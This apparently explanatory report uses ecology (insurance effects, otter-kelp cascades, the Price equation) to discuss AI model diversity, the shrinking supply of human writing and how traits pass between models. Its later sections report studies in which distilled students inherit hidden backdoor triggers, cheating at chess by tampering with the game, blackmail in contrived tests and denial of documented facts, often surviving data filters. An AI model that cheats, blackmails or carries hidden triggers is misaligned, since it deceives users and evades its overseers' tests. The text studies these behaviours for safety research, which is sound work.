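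Separate standards for choosing data can also do harm. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that organisations with little data miss the variety of the data as a whole when they filter synthetic text against their own examples, and that a shared reference significantly reduces collapse. Hodel and West's groups avoided this problem because they exchanged everything they wrote. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Schaffelder and Gatt's 2025 finding that models trained on synthetic data from a few sources are more fragile than models trained on data from many.

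### Diversity as insurance

Ecologists have a different reason to value diversity. A drought that kills one kind of grass may spare another, so a meadow with many species is less likely to lose most of its cover. Suppose the growth of each of M equally common species varies from year to year with variance σ², and any two species have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average growth is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

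With sixteen independent species, this is one sixteenth of σ². With a correlation of 0.5 between species, it is 53 percent of σ², and adding more species can never bring it below half. The argument is compatible with May's result because it concerns the meadow's total growth, which can be steady while individual populations rise and fall.

Hodel and West introduce their work with the Irish Potato Famine of the 1840s, when blight spread through a single crop, but their experiment includes no comparable shock that harms some models and spares others. Their result is closer to what ecologists call complementarity, as when shallow-rooted and deep-rooted plants draw on different water and together grow more even in an ordinary year. To test whether diversity also provides insurance against shocks, someone would have to corrupt one model's data and see whether the other models limited the damage.

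For diversity among AI models to work as insurance, a developer also has to notice a fault and turn to a model without it, whereas a drought-tolerant grass spreads into the gaps by itself. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to undo the effect of the Jones Foods transcripts on Claude Opus 4. A model that had learned from the same transcripts would not have helped, even if it differed from Opus 4 in every other respect.

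Current models may offer less of this protection than their number suggests. Allen School (2026) reports that ten language models asked for a metaphor about time may give similar answers, while ten people might give ten different ones. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found more variation between models. For example, each leading model drew on only a few of the possible people when asked for a story about a well-known member of some profession, but different models favoured different people. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 models on 155 topics and found that the claims in their output had become substantially more varied over three years, although larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones.

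These measurements concern what models write, but how well a mix of models protects against failure depends on whether they fail together, as deployed models with shared errors do. By the formula, sixteen models whose failures had a correlation of 0.5 would give about as much protection as two independent ones. Hodel and West propose subsidising specialised models trained on less common data. Their own comparisons support this more strongly than they support splitting up an existing dataset, and such models would also be less likely to pick up the same fault from the same source.

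## When the supply of human writing shrinks

In Wei and colleagues' networks, every model receives real data in every round, which keeps the models from drifting. People write much of that data on public websites. Many of them now ask models questions they would once have posted on these sites. If they write less as a result, today's models reduce the supply of human text for later ones. Ecologists study indirect effects of this kind as trophic cascades.

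### Otters, urchins and kelp

A trophic cascade is an indirect effect that passes along a food chain through at least one level in between. Off Alaska, sea otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, a large seaweed. More otters therefore mean fewer urchins and more kelp.

Fur traders wiped out the otters of southeast Alaska, but otters were reintroduced in the late 1960s and spread again. Gorra, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Southeast Alaskan kelp forests*, compared surveys of the seabed over three decades. In 1988, when otters were still rare in Sitka Sound, each square metre held about 1.5 kilograms of urchins and almost no kelp. By 2009 otters were common, urchin biomass had fallen by 99 percent, and there were 21 kelp plants per square metre. Hunters then raised their catch from about 53 otters a year to 272, which left the population about 70 percent smaller than it would otherwise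 have been. By 2018 urchins had risen to 0.25 kilograms per square metre and kelp had fallen to 8 plants.

Part of that last decline may have had another cause, because kelp also thinned in Torch Bay, where nobody hunts otters and urchins stayed scarce. Kelp density there fell from 21.5 plants per square metre in 2003 to 12.1 in 2019. The pattern within Sitka Sound is better evidence. Hunters preferred short trips, and in 2018 the waters near the town had the fewest otters, the least kelp and the most urchins. Kelp had shown no clear pattern of this kind in 2009.

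The cascade also appears on a larger scale. *Sea otters and kelp forests in Alaska* (1995) used 153 randomly chosen sites and found clear differences in urchins and kelp between places with and without otters. Wilmers, Estes and colleagues estimated in *Do trophic cascades affect the storage and flux of atmospheric carbon?* that kelp held 101 to 180 grams of carbon per square metre with otters and 8 to 14 without.

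In ecology, a top-down effect starts with a predator and moves down the food chain, while a bottom-up effect starts at the base. If kelp grows badly, for example, urchins have less to eat, and eventually so do otters. Estes recalls that in 1970 ecologists had little precedent for thinking about top-down effects, and that the early view was that food supply determined the numbers at each level. Both kinds occur. Dayton (1998) describes a kelp forest in which a shift in ocean climate shrank the dominant kelp, while the loss of most large animals, including otters, had no visible effect on the plants.

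### How strong was the wolf cascade?

Even a famous cascade can be hard to measure. Wolves had disappeared from Yellowstone National Park by the 1920s, and elk then browsed the streamside willows heavily. Wolves returned in 1995 and 1996. Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* that the average crown volume of willows grew by about 1,500 percent between 2001 and 2020, a stronger response than plants showed in most published cascades.

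They had no measurements of volume for these plants and calculated it from height, with a formula equivalent to

volume = 0.31 × height^3.25,

in metres and cubic metres. A willow that doubles in height therefore counts as 9.5 times as large. The average height had roughly doubled, from 92 to 192 centimetres.

*Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) objected that a volume calculated from height adds no new evidence, and that the formula suits dome-shaped willows but not heavily browsed ones. Only three of the 22 plots surveyed in 2020 had also been surveyed in 2001. Human hunters outside the park had also reduced elk numbers. Hobbs and colleagues, who published the height data, had also run a long field experiment that varied browsing and water supply. They concluded that the cascade was weak because groundwater had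 become scarcer and elk and bison kept browsing.

In IFLScience's *Yellowstone's Wolves And The Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now*, Ripple says the study used crown volume because it captures a plant's size and growth in an ecologically meaningful way. That is a reasonable argument for the measure, but the problem with the plots remains and would distort a comparison of heights just as much. The two sides agree that the wolves' return did not simply undo the damage. Beavers had gone, streams had cut deeper into their beds, and the water table had dropped.

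### The questions that programmers stopped posting

For AI models, the suspected chain runs through sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly ask and answer questions. People post there, models learn from the posts, programmers ask the models, and fewer people post. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

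| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Stack Overflow's question counts for a single month change with the date of the query. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gave 1,076 questions for June 2026 and 1,442 for July. KIberblick's later query returned 1,705 for June and 1,175 for July. Deletions can explain the lower July count but not the higher June count. These differences of a few hundred questions are small compared with the 99 percent fall since ChatGPT's release.

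The cause of the fall is less certain than its size. The number of questions had nearly halved before ChatGPT existed, and many users blamed brusque moderation. Poleg adds in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a moderators' strike in 2023 and later changes to the rules on AI content also affected the question counts, so the fall cannot all be due to AI.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, tried to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who could not officially use ChatGPT. The other two dealt with mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. A general decline in posting would have appeared on all five sites. Relative to the other four, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16 percent on average after the release and by about 25 percent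 by the end of April 2023. Votes per post did not change, so the missing posts were not just bad ones.

The estimate could be too low, because some people in Russia and China got access to ChatGPT anyway, or too high, if Stack Overflow had problems of its own in those months. It is still the best evidence that ChatGPT caused part of the early decline.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the much larger fall since then by extending the trend from before ChatGPT and comparing it with the actual number of questions. Across 30 programming languages, questions were about 80 percent below the trend after three years. The study had no comparison sites, so this figure also includes the effects of everything else that changed. But languages with more earlier posts lost more questions, as expected if models answer best where they had the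 most to learn from. Earlier volume explains only about a quarter of the variation between languages.

Basic questions fell the most. Han and colleagues had a Qwen model, checked against human labels, sort 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions went from 33 percent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years later, while advanced ones went from 15 to 54 percent. But the total was much smaller by then. If Python questions also fell 80 percent below trend, basic questions were about 96 percent below trend and advanced ones about 28 percent.

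When people ask fewer questions, experts have fewer to answer. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. Users who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers after the release. Those who had mostly asked questions asked less and answered more, but their answers came to resemble GPT-3.5's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Some of the remaining posts are therefore probably model output, although the site bans it, so a count of posts would overstate the supply of human writing. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which the users with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

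### Wikipedia's smaller losses

Wikipedia has lost far less. PPC Land reports that its human traffic fell by 8 percent in a year, even as automated crawlers pushed total visits up. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) describes a University of Washington estimate that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5 percent. Google disputes the measure. PPC Land also reports a randomized experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, in which clicks to outside websites fell by 39.8 percent when a summary appeared. That figure can be much higher because it covers all kinds of websites and only the searches that produced a summary.

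Edits matter more than visits for the supply of text. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which both views and edits declined more for Wikipedia articles that overlapped heavily with ChatGPT's answers. Because this is a comparison between articles, it doesn't show how much editing Wikipedia lost overall. Losing readers probably harms an encyclopedia less directly than a question-and-answer site, because an editor can improve an article without waiting for a reader to ask something. According to Han and colleagues, Reddit, where people come more for company, saw no comparable drop over the same period.

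### How much of the web models write

While some people write less, models are adding text. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector Open Pangram scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and the team counted scores of 0.2 or more as meaningful signs of AI writing or editing. In July 2026, 10 percent of pages met that standard, as did 35 percent of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

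In the snapshots from before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages, presumably almost all of them by mistake. If it still mislabels human pages that often, the true share in July 2026 was nearer 9 percent, plus whatever AI text it missed. The same company's commercial detector gave the same label on 96 percent of 62,370 pages, but the two would agree on about 90 percent by chance because both label most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. The two detectors may also make the same mistakes because they come from one company.

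The 35 percent figure is less reliable, since only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date and those pages may be unusual. It matches a finding by Dolezal and colleagues, which Pew cites, that 35 percent of newly published websites in the Internet Archive contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, an article on AI companies' bulk purchases of old books, gives a figure of 51.72 percent of new online content, which it attributes to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Models thus seem to have written or helped write a third to a half of new online content, but only about a tenth of what a crawler finds. The share also varies by domain, and in early 2026 it was about 9 percent on .com sites and 1 percent on .edu and .gov sites.

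None of these figures measures the share of AI text in any model's training data. Developers filter the pages they collect, so that share could be lower or higher than the web's, depending on the filter.

### A large stock with a small inflow

Stack Overflow's archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers still exists, but new material has almost stopped arriving. An executive at the company, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that predictions of the site's demise confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. But a large archive can hide a lack of new material for years, as an example with invented numbers shows.

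A site holds 100 units of useful text. Each year a tenth of it goes out of date and visitors write 10 new units, so the stock stays at 100. Then a model that has learned from the site begins to answer 90 percent of people's questions, and visits and new posts fall by 90 percent. As the stock ages, the share of questions the model can answer shrinks in proportion, and the people it fails go back to the site. The stock then changes according to

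next year's stock = 0.9 × stock + 10 × (1 − 0.9 × stock/100) = 0.81 × stock + 10.

It settles at about 53 units, where the model answers 47 percent of questions and visitors post about half as much as they used to. This level is stable because any deviation from it shrinks by 19 percent each year.

The outcome is different if the developer has other sources of data and the model keeps answering 90 percent of questions however old the site's text becomes. People then have no added reason to return to the site, so they write only 1 unit a year and the stock falls towards 10.

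| Years after the model's release | Stock if the model depends on the site | Stock if the developer has other sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 91 | 91 |
| 5 | 69 | 63 |
| 10 | 58 | 41 |
| Long run | 53 | 10 |

After one year, the inflow has fallen by 90 percent but the stock by only 9 percent, so someone watching only the stock would notice little.

The first of these outcomes is probably too hopeful, because it assumes that the site works as well as before when people return. If the experts have left, new questions go unanswered and the askers leave again. That would be an Allee effect, like the critical population size for collaborating AI agents, and it would give the site two stable states, one busy and one nearly empty. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system that has tipped into a new state may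 not recover when the original conditions return. Yellowstone's willows had a similar problem when the wolves returned, because the beavers were gone.

### What developers use instead

Developers can also pay for archives. OpenAI became a partner of Stack Overflow in 2024. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) appears on a company blog that advertises data licences next to survey results showing that developers' use of AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 79 percent in 2025. *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows down some scrapers. PPC Land reports that Reddit's data licences brought in $36 million in one quarter, against $549 million from advertising. A licence gives access to existing text, but it adds new text only if the money brings writers back.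 Licensing can also narrow access for everyone else. The official public copies of Stack Overflow's data no longer appear on archive.org, and volunteers publish an unofficial replacement, Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025).

Old books are another source, and those printed before 2022 are almost certainly free of chatbot text. TMTPost, citing 404 Media, reports that AI companies buy used books through an intermediary in lots of 1,000 to a million. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in about a year on millions of printed books, which workers cut apart, scanned and discarded. A US judge ruled in 2025 that training on books the company had bought was lawful, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Books add a great deal of human writing that the web lacks, but the supply is finite, and old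 books don't cover later developments, such as error messages in new software.

Developers can pay for new material. They can hire specialists to write and grade answers, which volunteers on public sites did for free. Companies also pay for data other than text. Han and colleagues mention gig workers who wear head-mounted cameras while they cook and clean, so that companies can train robots on the footage.

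Users also supply new material whenever they talk to a chatbot. Programmers still describe their problems in detail, and a follow-up message often shows whether the suggested fix worked. So some of the writing that Stack Overflow lost has moved into these conversations. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only OpenAI can learn from conversations with ChatGPT, which could strengthen a company that is already ahead. Experts also can't correct a private answer, and the next person with the same problem can't find it.

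Programming tasks that a machine can check are a further substitute for human writing. Developers can reward a model for writing programs that pass tests, without needing new posts from people. This probably helps to explain why models improved so much at programming while posting on Stack Overflow fell sharply. That improvement is the strongest evidence that losing one site need not hold back the models that once relied on it. It is weaker evidence for subjects such as local history or medical practice, where no automated test can settle most questions. Even for new programming tools, KIberblick calls it an open question whether documentation and code can replace public questions and answers.

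### Cascade or depletion?

"Trophic cascade" fits one step of this process. ChatGPT drew away people who asked questions, and the people who answered them then wrote less, which looks like an indirect effect through a level in between. But askers and answerers support each other and decline together, which makes them more like a plant and its pollinator than like urchins and kelp. In the otter chain, each level eats the next, so a gain for one is a loss for its neighbour.

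"Depletion of a shared resource" comes closer, although training a model on a post does not remove the post, as overfishing removes fish. Stack Overflow's archive is still nearly complete, but very few new posts are being added. A wood where deer eat every seedling is in much the same condition. The old trees can stand for decades, so a count of trunks hardly changes until they begin to die.

Bottom-up theory would predict that models decline as the supply of human writing shrinks, but only if developers have nothing else to train them on. Gorra and colleagues cite food-web models in which human hunters made a coastal ecosystem more resilient by switching to other prey when one kind grew scarce, which gave the scarce prey time to recover. Forums don't recover this way when developers switch to old books or machine-checked tasks. Programmers leave a forum because they use the models instead,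 and if better substitute data improves the models, programmers have even less reason to return.

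## How traits pass from model to model

Natural selection can spread a trait among AI models only if offspring tend to inherit it. A derived model inherits traits through its weights, which start as a copy of its parent's. A student model inherits traits by training on its teacher's outputs, even if it shares none of the teacher's weights. Developers who run short of human writing can train students this way, but the students may pick up more than the skills the developers wanted.

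### Families on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) looks for family resemblance among the 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository.

Developers who upload a fine-tuned model can add a tag naming the model it came from. Following these tags back to a base model gives a family tree. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations, and some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations. The trees leave out every derived model whose developer didn't add the tag.

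Laufer and colleagues measured the resemblance between models by comparing the short records that Hugging Face keeps for them, which list each model's licence, languages, task and other details. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how closely the weighted counts for two models matched. They left out merged models, which have more than one parent.

Relatives resembled one another more than random pairs did, but siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random tenth of its parent's entries, it would share 90 percent of them with its parent but only about 81 percent with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike only if they tend to change in the same way, for instance if both replace a Llama licence with a more permissive one and cut a list of ten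 languages down to English. The tag that names the parent may add to the effect, because siblings share it and the parent lacks it. But the team found the same general pattern when it compared model cards, the longer documents in which developers describe their models.

The changes had clear directions. Licences differed between parent and child in 15 percent of cases, mostly changing from restrictive ones, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, to permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the parent's terms. Lists of supported languages shrank towards English. A child's model card was about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 percent of derived models had cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated.

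All of this concerns how developers describe their models, not how the models behave. A model fine-tuned from a multilingual parent may still answer in French when its record lists only English, and a licence isn't recorded in the weights. So the study is good evidence that developers' habits and markets push descriptions in particular directions, but it can't show whether a bias or a security flaw passes from parent to child. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct evidence of this. Prompts that attackers have optimised to make a base model misbehave work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised on an unrelated model.

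### Reconstructing a lineage

A flaw of this kind is harder to trace if a descendant's developer names the wrong parent or none. Ogawa and colleagues infer parentage from how well each model predicts different sets of training examples. Suppose one developer fine-tunes a base model on medical questions, and another fine-tunes the resulting model on legal ones. The second fine-tuned model predicts both sets unusually well, but the first does so only for the medical set, which shows the order in which they were made. The method scores every possible parent-child pair in this way and picks the family tree with the highest total score.

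In 25 trees that the team built from three base models, the method identified the right parent 74 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent by chance in a tree of seven models. The conditions were favourable because the team knew the base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, had the actual training examples, and could query every model in the tree. On Hugging Face, some intermediate models are likely to be missing.

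Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use model weights to test one claimed parent at a time. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent's training started from. This gives a third model, which should contain what the child lost or changed. If the claim is true, the parent's responses to test inputs should match a combination of the child's and the third model's. The test is meant to expose people who pass off a stolen model as their own or falsely claim to have made a successful model's parent.

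### A preference hidden in numbers

Both methods look for inheritance through weights. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described a form of inheritance through outputs, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then named the owl. Nature Asia lists the study as published in Nature in April 2026.

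Harmful traits also passed through numbers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that when a teacher gave malicious answers, students trained on its numbers became more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. The researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that other hints had slipped through. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could do no better than chance at telling which ones went with a trait.

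*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that transfer to GPT-4.1 nano fell sharply when Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all of a teacher's answers. The shuffled data contained the same numbers, so a few suspicious ones can't explain the transfer.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how small changes in the weights alter the model's outputs on the training examples. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jd. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

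d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training examples are about.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on a teacher's answers can pass on an unrelated trait. The model's answer to a number task is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 1, so its answer to the number task also becomes 1. A student that starts with both weights at 0 and learns to give this answer raises them equally, to 0.5. It now has half the teacher's liking for owls, though its training included no text about them. In a different base model, the liking for owls might depend on a third weight, c, and the same training would leave that liking unchanged.

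The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes many, and it doesn't predict how strong the effect will be. It also guarantees nothing about models that start from different weights, which fits Cloud and colleagues' finding that traits did not pass between such models.

### How fragile is the effect?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-1 adapter has 2,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Nief and colleagues found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when they trained all the weights.

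Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found a flaw in Nief and colleagues' comparison, which used the same learning rate, or size of training step, for every rank, although small adapters need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, students with the smallest adapters picked up the most from their teacher. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the trait also passed strongly to students with all their weights trained, so the transfer does not depend on adapters.

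Feng and colleagues suspect that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise individual lists, whereas a constrained one must find a simple change that accounts for many lists at once, which may be a liking for cats. Adding data has a similar effect to constraining the student, because it makes memorising harder. Large adapters picked up the trait less from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800 different ones. If this holds for other traits, the large datasets that developers use would strengthen the transfer.

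This criticism doesn't affect Nief and colleagues' other finding, that an inherited trait can depend on the standing instruction used in training. Feng and colleagues used the same instruction in training and testing, so their results don't bear on this. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with a standing instruction telling the student that it was Qwen. At one adapter size, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers with that instruction and 13 percent without it, compared with 9 percent before training. A safety test that uses a different instruction from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited trait.

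*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the student learns a direction in its internal activity that imitates the teacher's prompt. Directions taken from one version of the model OLMo 3 helped predict number lists written by another version, but this did not work across model families. The proposal would explain why a shared base model matters so much. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that, along with the teacher's preference, students tend to acquire similar ones, such as for related animals or neighbouring shades of colour.

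### Skills, triggers and cheating

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a one-line prompt could also produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complex ones. They made a Qwen model cheat at chess against an engine that it could beat only by tampering with the game. Students trained on 100,000 of its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games. The original model did so in 10.9 percent, and students trained on numbers from models without the cheating trait in at most 7.3 percent. (Whether cheating then gains ground in a population is a question about selection.)

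Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on numbers, answered in French for 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and for no other prompts. Security researchers worry about such hidden triggers, called backdoors, because a test that doesn't include the trigger will miss them. Students also became better at counting letters after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

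In the chess and French experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the token it chose. When a student saw only the chosen tokens, transferring the French backdoor took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000, and the student responded to at most 17 percent of the names. This matters for companies that train on a competitor's outputs, because public chatbots typically return text without the full probabilities. These companies also usually have a different base model from the competitor's.

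### Different starting models

Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron on the letter-counting Qwen model's answers. Nemotron counted correctly in 9.5 percent of cases, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. But Tang and colleagues showed that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary for transfer. They used models from the OLMo family and from Pythia, a family of small models that researchers have trained repeatedly with different starting weights and data orders. They counted how many students were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and measured by how much these students exceeded their own controls.

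| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical (median) increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is much stronger and more reliable when models share a starting point, though one student with different starting weights and data order gained 61 points. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the student's general language ability also declined.

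Part of the signal may be simple enough for any model to learn. Tang and colleagues replaced a Pythia teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the usual effect, compared with 5 to 36 percent for OLMo. This contrasts with the shuffling result for GPT-4.1 nano, so different models seem to carry the signal in different ways.

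Some developers now have the student write the text while the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues found that sharing a base model did not consistently increase transfer under this method. The probabilities can reveal a preference directly, because a teacher that prefers bears gives "bear" a higher probability even where the student wrote about something else. Removing animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer. A filter that checks only the text would not detect a preference passed on through the probabilities.

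### Why deleting examples often fails

Most distillation uses ordinary answers instead of random numbers, and traits pass between model families more easily this way. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, Flash picked up two of Pro's unwanted habits: doubting that the year was 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Flash largely did not pick up these habits when other companies' models answered the same prompts. The two Gemini models have different starting weights, so the team doubts that subliminal learning in the narrow sense was the cause.

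The team then tried to remove the date confusion by deleting the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date, but this had almost no effect. Keeping those prompts and replacing Gemini's answers with those from Olmo's data removed the confusion. The same happened for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found a similar pattern with publicly available models. Google's Gemma 4 blackmails in nearly every run of the test, and training an NVIDIA model on Gemma's answers raised its blackmail rate from 5 to 26 percent. Deleting the role-play prompts left the rate at 26 percent, but having a Qwen model answer those prompts instead cut it to 9 percent. The result depends on the student model, since a Qwen base model trained on Gemma's answers hardly ever blackmailed.

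Conmy also trained a Llama model on 20,000 answers from a Qwen model. A filter found only four answers that touched on topics sensitive in China and removed them. The Llama model still denied about 35 percent of documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, compared with 1 percent before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced this to about 5 percent.

Deleting examples leaves the student without guidance on a topic, so it may fall back on a general inclination learned from the remaining answers. Replacing the examples gives it a different behaviour to learn. Google DeepMind favours roughly this explanation, but can't yet tell whether the inclination comes from a general personality that the student infers or from milder examples that the filter missed. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work in which people and models could often find subtle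 traces of a teacher's preference in text that had passed a strict filter. Better filters may therefore help with ordinary text, but are unlikely to help with numbers if the model that wrote the numbers can't detect the signal.

Another defence is to examine the student instead of its data. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) introduce a "weight lens" that identified nearly every student's hidden trait from its weights alone. They needed it partly because a trait can surface in unexpected places. When an image generator used a student as its text reader, it drew the student's favourite animal more often, though some other traits did not show in the pictures. The lens requires access to the weights, which customers of most commercial chatbots don't have.

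### How much of a trait survives

Biologists measure how much of their parents' difference from the average offspring inherit. A rough equivalent for models is the fraction of the gap between an untrained student model and its teacher that training closes.

| Trait | Teacher and student | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Same base model | 27% | 95% | 60% | 48% |
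| Trying to cheat at chess | Same base model | 11% | about 100% | 58% | 53% |
| French after a woman's name | Same base model | about 0% | 96% | 24% | 25% |
| Blackmail, after deleting role-play | Gemma to Nemotron | 5% | about 100% | 26% | 23% |
| Denying facts about China, after filtering | Qwen to Llama | 1% | 44% | 35% | 79% |

The rows come from experiments by Dubiński and colleagues and by Conmy, which differ too much for the traits to be ranked. The researchers chose settings in which they hoped to see transfer, so a typical trait may well pass on less. But the range suggests that inheritance through outputs is usually partial, whereas a derived model starts with everything its parent had. If each student closed half the gap to its teacher and then taught the next, an eighth of the original trait would remain after three generations. A trait can also get stronger, as when Google DeepMind's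 students blackmailed more often than their teachers. A trait that fades at each step can still spread if developers keep choosing the models that show it most strongly as the next teachers.

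## Selection for deception and cheating

Suppose models that cheat more attract more users, while developers train each new version to cheat less. Whether the average model becomes more or less prone to cheating depends on which effect is larger. Biologists compare such effects with an equation that George Price worked out around 1970.

### The Price equation

Let xᵢ be model i's share of all use and zᵢ its cheating rate, the fraction of tasks on which it cheats. Its fitness fᵢ is the rate at which people adopt, copy or build on it relative to other models. Bars mark averages over the population, so f̄ = Σᵢ xᵢfᵢ and z̄ = Σᵢ xᵢzᵢ. After one round, model i's successors make up a share xᵢfᵢ/f̄ of the population. If they cheat at an average rate of zᵢ′, the new population average is

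Σᵢ (xᵢfᵢ/f̄) zᵢ′.

Splitting zᵢ′ into the parent's rate zᵢ and the change zᵢ′ − zᵢ, and then subtracting the old average, gives

change in z̄ = Σᵢ xᵢ(fᵢ/f̄ − 1)zᵢ + Σᵢ (xᵢfᵢ/f̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

The left-hand sum is the covariance between relative fitness and cheating. It is positive if models that cheat more than average tend to leave more successors. The right-hand sum is the average change in cheating from parent to successor, weighted by each parent's number of successors. The change in average cheating is therefore the effect of selection plus the effect of imperfect inheritance.

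Here is an example with three invented models, whose developers cut the cheating rate by a fifth in each successor:

| Model | Share before | Fitness | Cheating rate | Share after selection | Successors' cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1.0 | 2% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| B | 30% | 1.2 | 5% | 31.0% | 4% |
| C | 20% | 1.5 | 10% | 25.9% | 8% |

Before selection, the average cheating rate is 4.5 percent. The average fitness is 1.16, so C's share grows by a factor of 1.5/1.16 and A's shrinks. Selection alone would raise the average cheating rate to 5.0 percent, but the developers' cut in cheating rates then lowers it to 4.0 percent. A cut of a tenth would only have kept the average at 4.5 percent. More than half of the reduction comes from C, although it supplies only about a quarter of the successors, so developers gain most by correcting a model that is both popular and prone to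 cheating.

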